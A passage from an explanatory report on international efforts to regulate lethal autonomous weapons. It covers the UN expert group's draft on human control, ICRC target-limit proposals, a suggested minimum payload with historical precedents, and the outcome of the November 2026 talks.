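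Lundgren and Wood consider the definition far too broad. A system built only to destroy equipment can still kill, for example when debris from its target falls on a town. Because the definition includes the words "capable of", many missile interceptors could count as lethal autonomous weapons.

The draft that the experts took into their last week set out what control should involve. Besides the limits on time, area and number of attacks, a responsible chain of command would assess each use, only a person could change the mission's settings, and users could switch the weapon off, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Human Rights Watch asked for the word "human" to apply to both control and judgement. Türkiye's delegate later quoted the wording as "control and human judgment", in which "human" applies only to judgement.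 Türkiye also stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control.

The ICRC wanted firmer limits on targets. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, much like the rule against anti-personnel mines. It also proposed restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These stay military, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day may become a lawful target, but may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. The experts adopted neither proposal.

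Compliance with these rules would be hard to check, because two drones can look identical even if only one needs a pilot, and a software update can turn one into the other. Inspectors would have to examine the software or trust the owner. The disputes over Libya and Chasiv Yar show how hard it is to establish afterwards what a drone did by itself.

### Limits on size and payload

Russell has instead suggested a minimum size or payload for autonomous weapons, which inspectors could check with a scale. This limit would allow large weapons that attack tanks or ships and rule out tiny ones cheap enough to send against people by the thousand.

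The idea has old precedents. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states renounced explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams because small exploding bullets added to soldiers' suffering without military need. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans bombs that scatter smaller bombs, exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than 4 kg, can detect and engage a single target, and has devices to make it harmless if it fails. This exemption treats the ability to find a target as a safeguard, whereas the talks on autonomous weapons treat it mainly as a risk.

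Export controls are strictest for missiles and drones that can carry heavy payloads over long distances. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven countries founded in 1987, members normally refuse to export those that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The rules are looser for drones that fly 300 km with a smaller payload, and the United States has since relaxed its interpretation of the rules for slower drones such as the Reaper.

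The table applies the three approaches to weapons described earlier, using an invented minimum payload of 20 kg.

| Weapon | Counts as autonomous under the UN text | Breaks a 20 kg minimum for autonomous weapons | Exceeds the missile threshold of 300 km and 500 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with a pilot | No | No | No |
| Quadcopter that picks its own targets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mini Harpy, 7 kg warhead | Yes | Yes | No |
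| Harpy, up to 32 kg | Yes | No | No |
| Original Shahed, flying to fixed coordinates | No | No | No |
| Reaper | No | No | Yes |
| M113 with explosives, under remote control | No | No | No |

None of the three rules covers the piloted FPV drone, the original Shahed or the explosive M113, although such weapons cause most of the harm in the casualty records and destroy whole buildings. Only the ordinary laws of war restrain these weapons. The new rules would mainly prevent future harm, so their value depends heavily on whether Russell is right about the operator limit.

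A minimum payload would also put more bystanders at risk in each strike, because a 20 kg charge endangers about 3.5 times the area that a 3 kg charge does. Makers could get round the minimum by building a large drone that releases small ones. A Geran has already carried two FPV drones on its back, so the rule would have to apply to each weapon separately. Limits on control and size could work together, since a minimum payload is easier to check than a control rule, and a control rule covers the large weapons that the minimum allows.

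### The UN talks after November 2026

The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons cut much of its draft in its final days. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph that would have had states refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, as the transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. The final version also dropped references to design, ethics, predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The text still requires human control and judgement. The United States wanted flexibility over how people exercise that judgement, according to Reuters'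 *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

Before the November review conference, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiating an instrument, according to Anews. But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Russia held up stronger rules and the United States also opposed binding ones, according to LB.ua. In September, Russia's delegate had argued that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

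The conference agreed to "develop" an instrument after some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have until 2028 to draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute behind *Slaughterbots*, complained that states had settled for a 14th year of talk.

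States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. Both would probably stay out of this one too, and Russia is the country whose autonomous drones have reportedly killed civilians.
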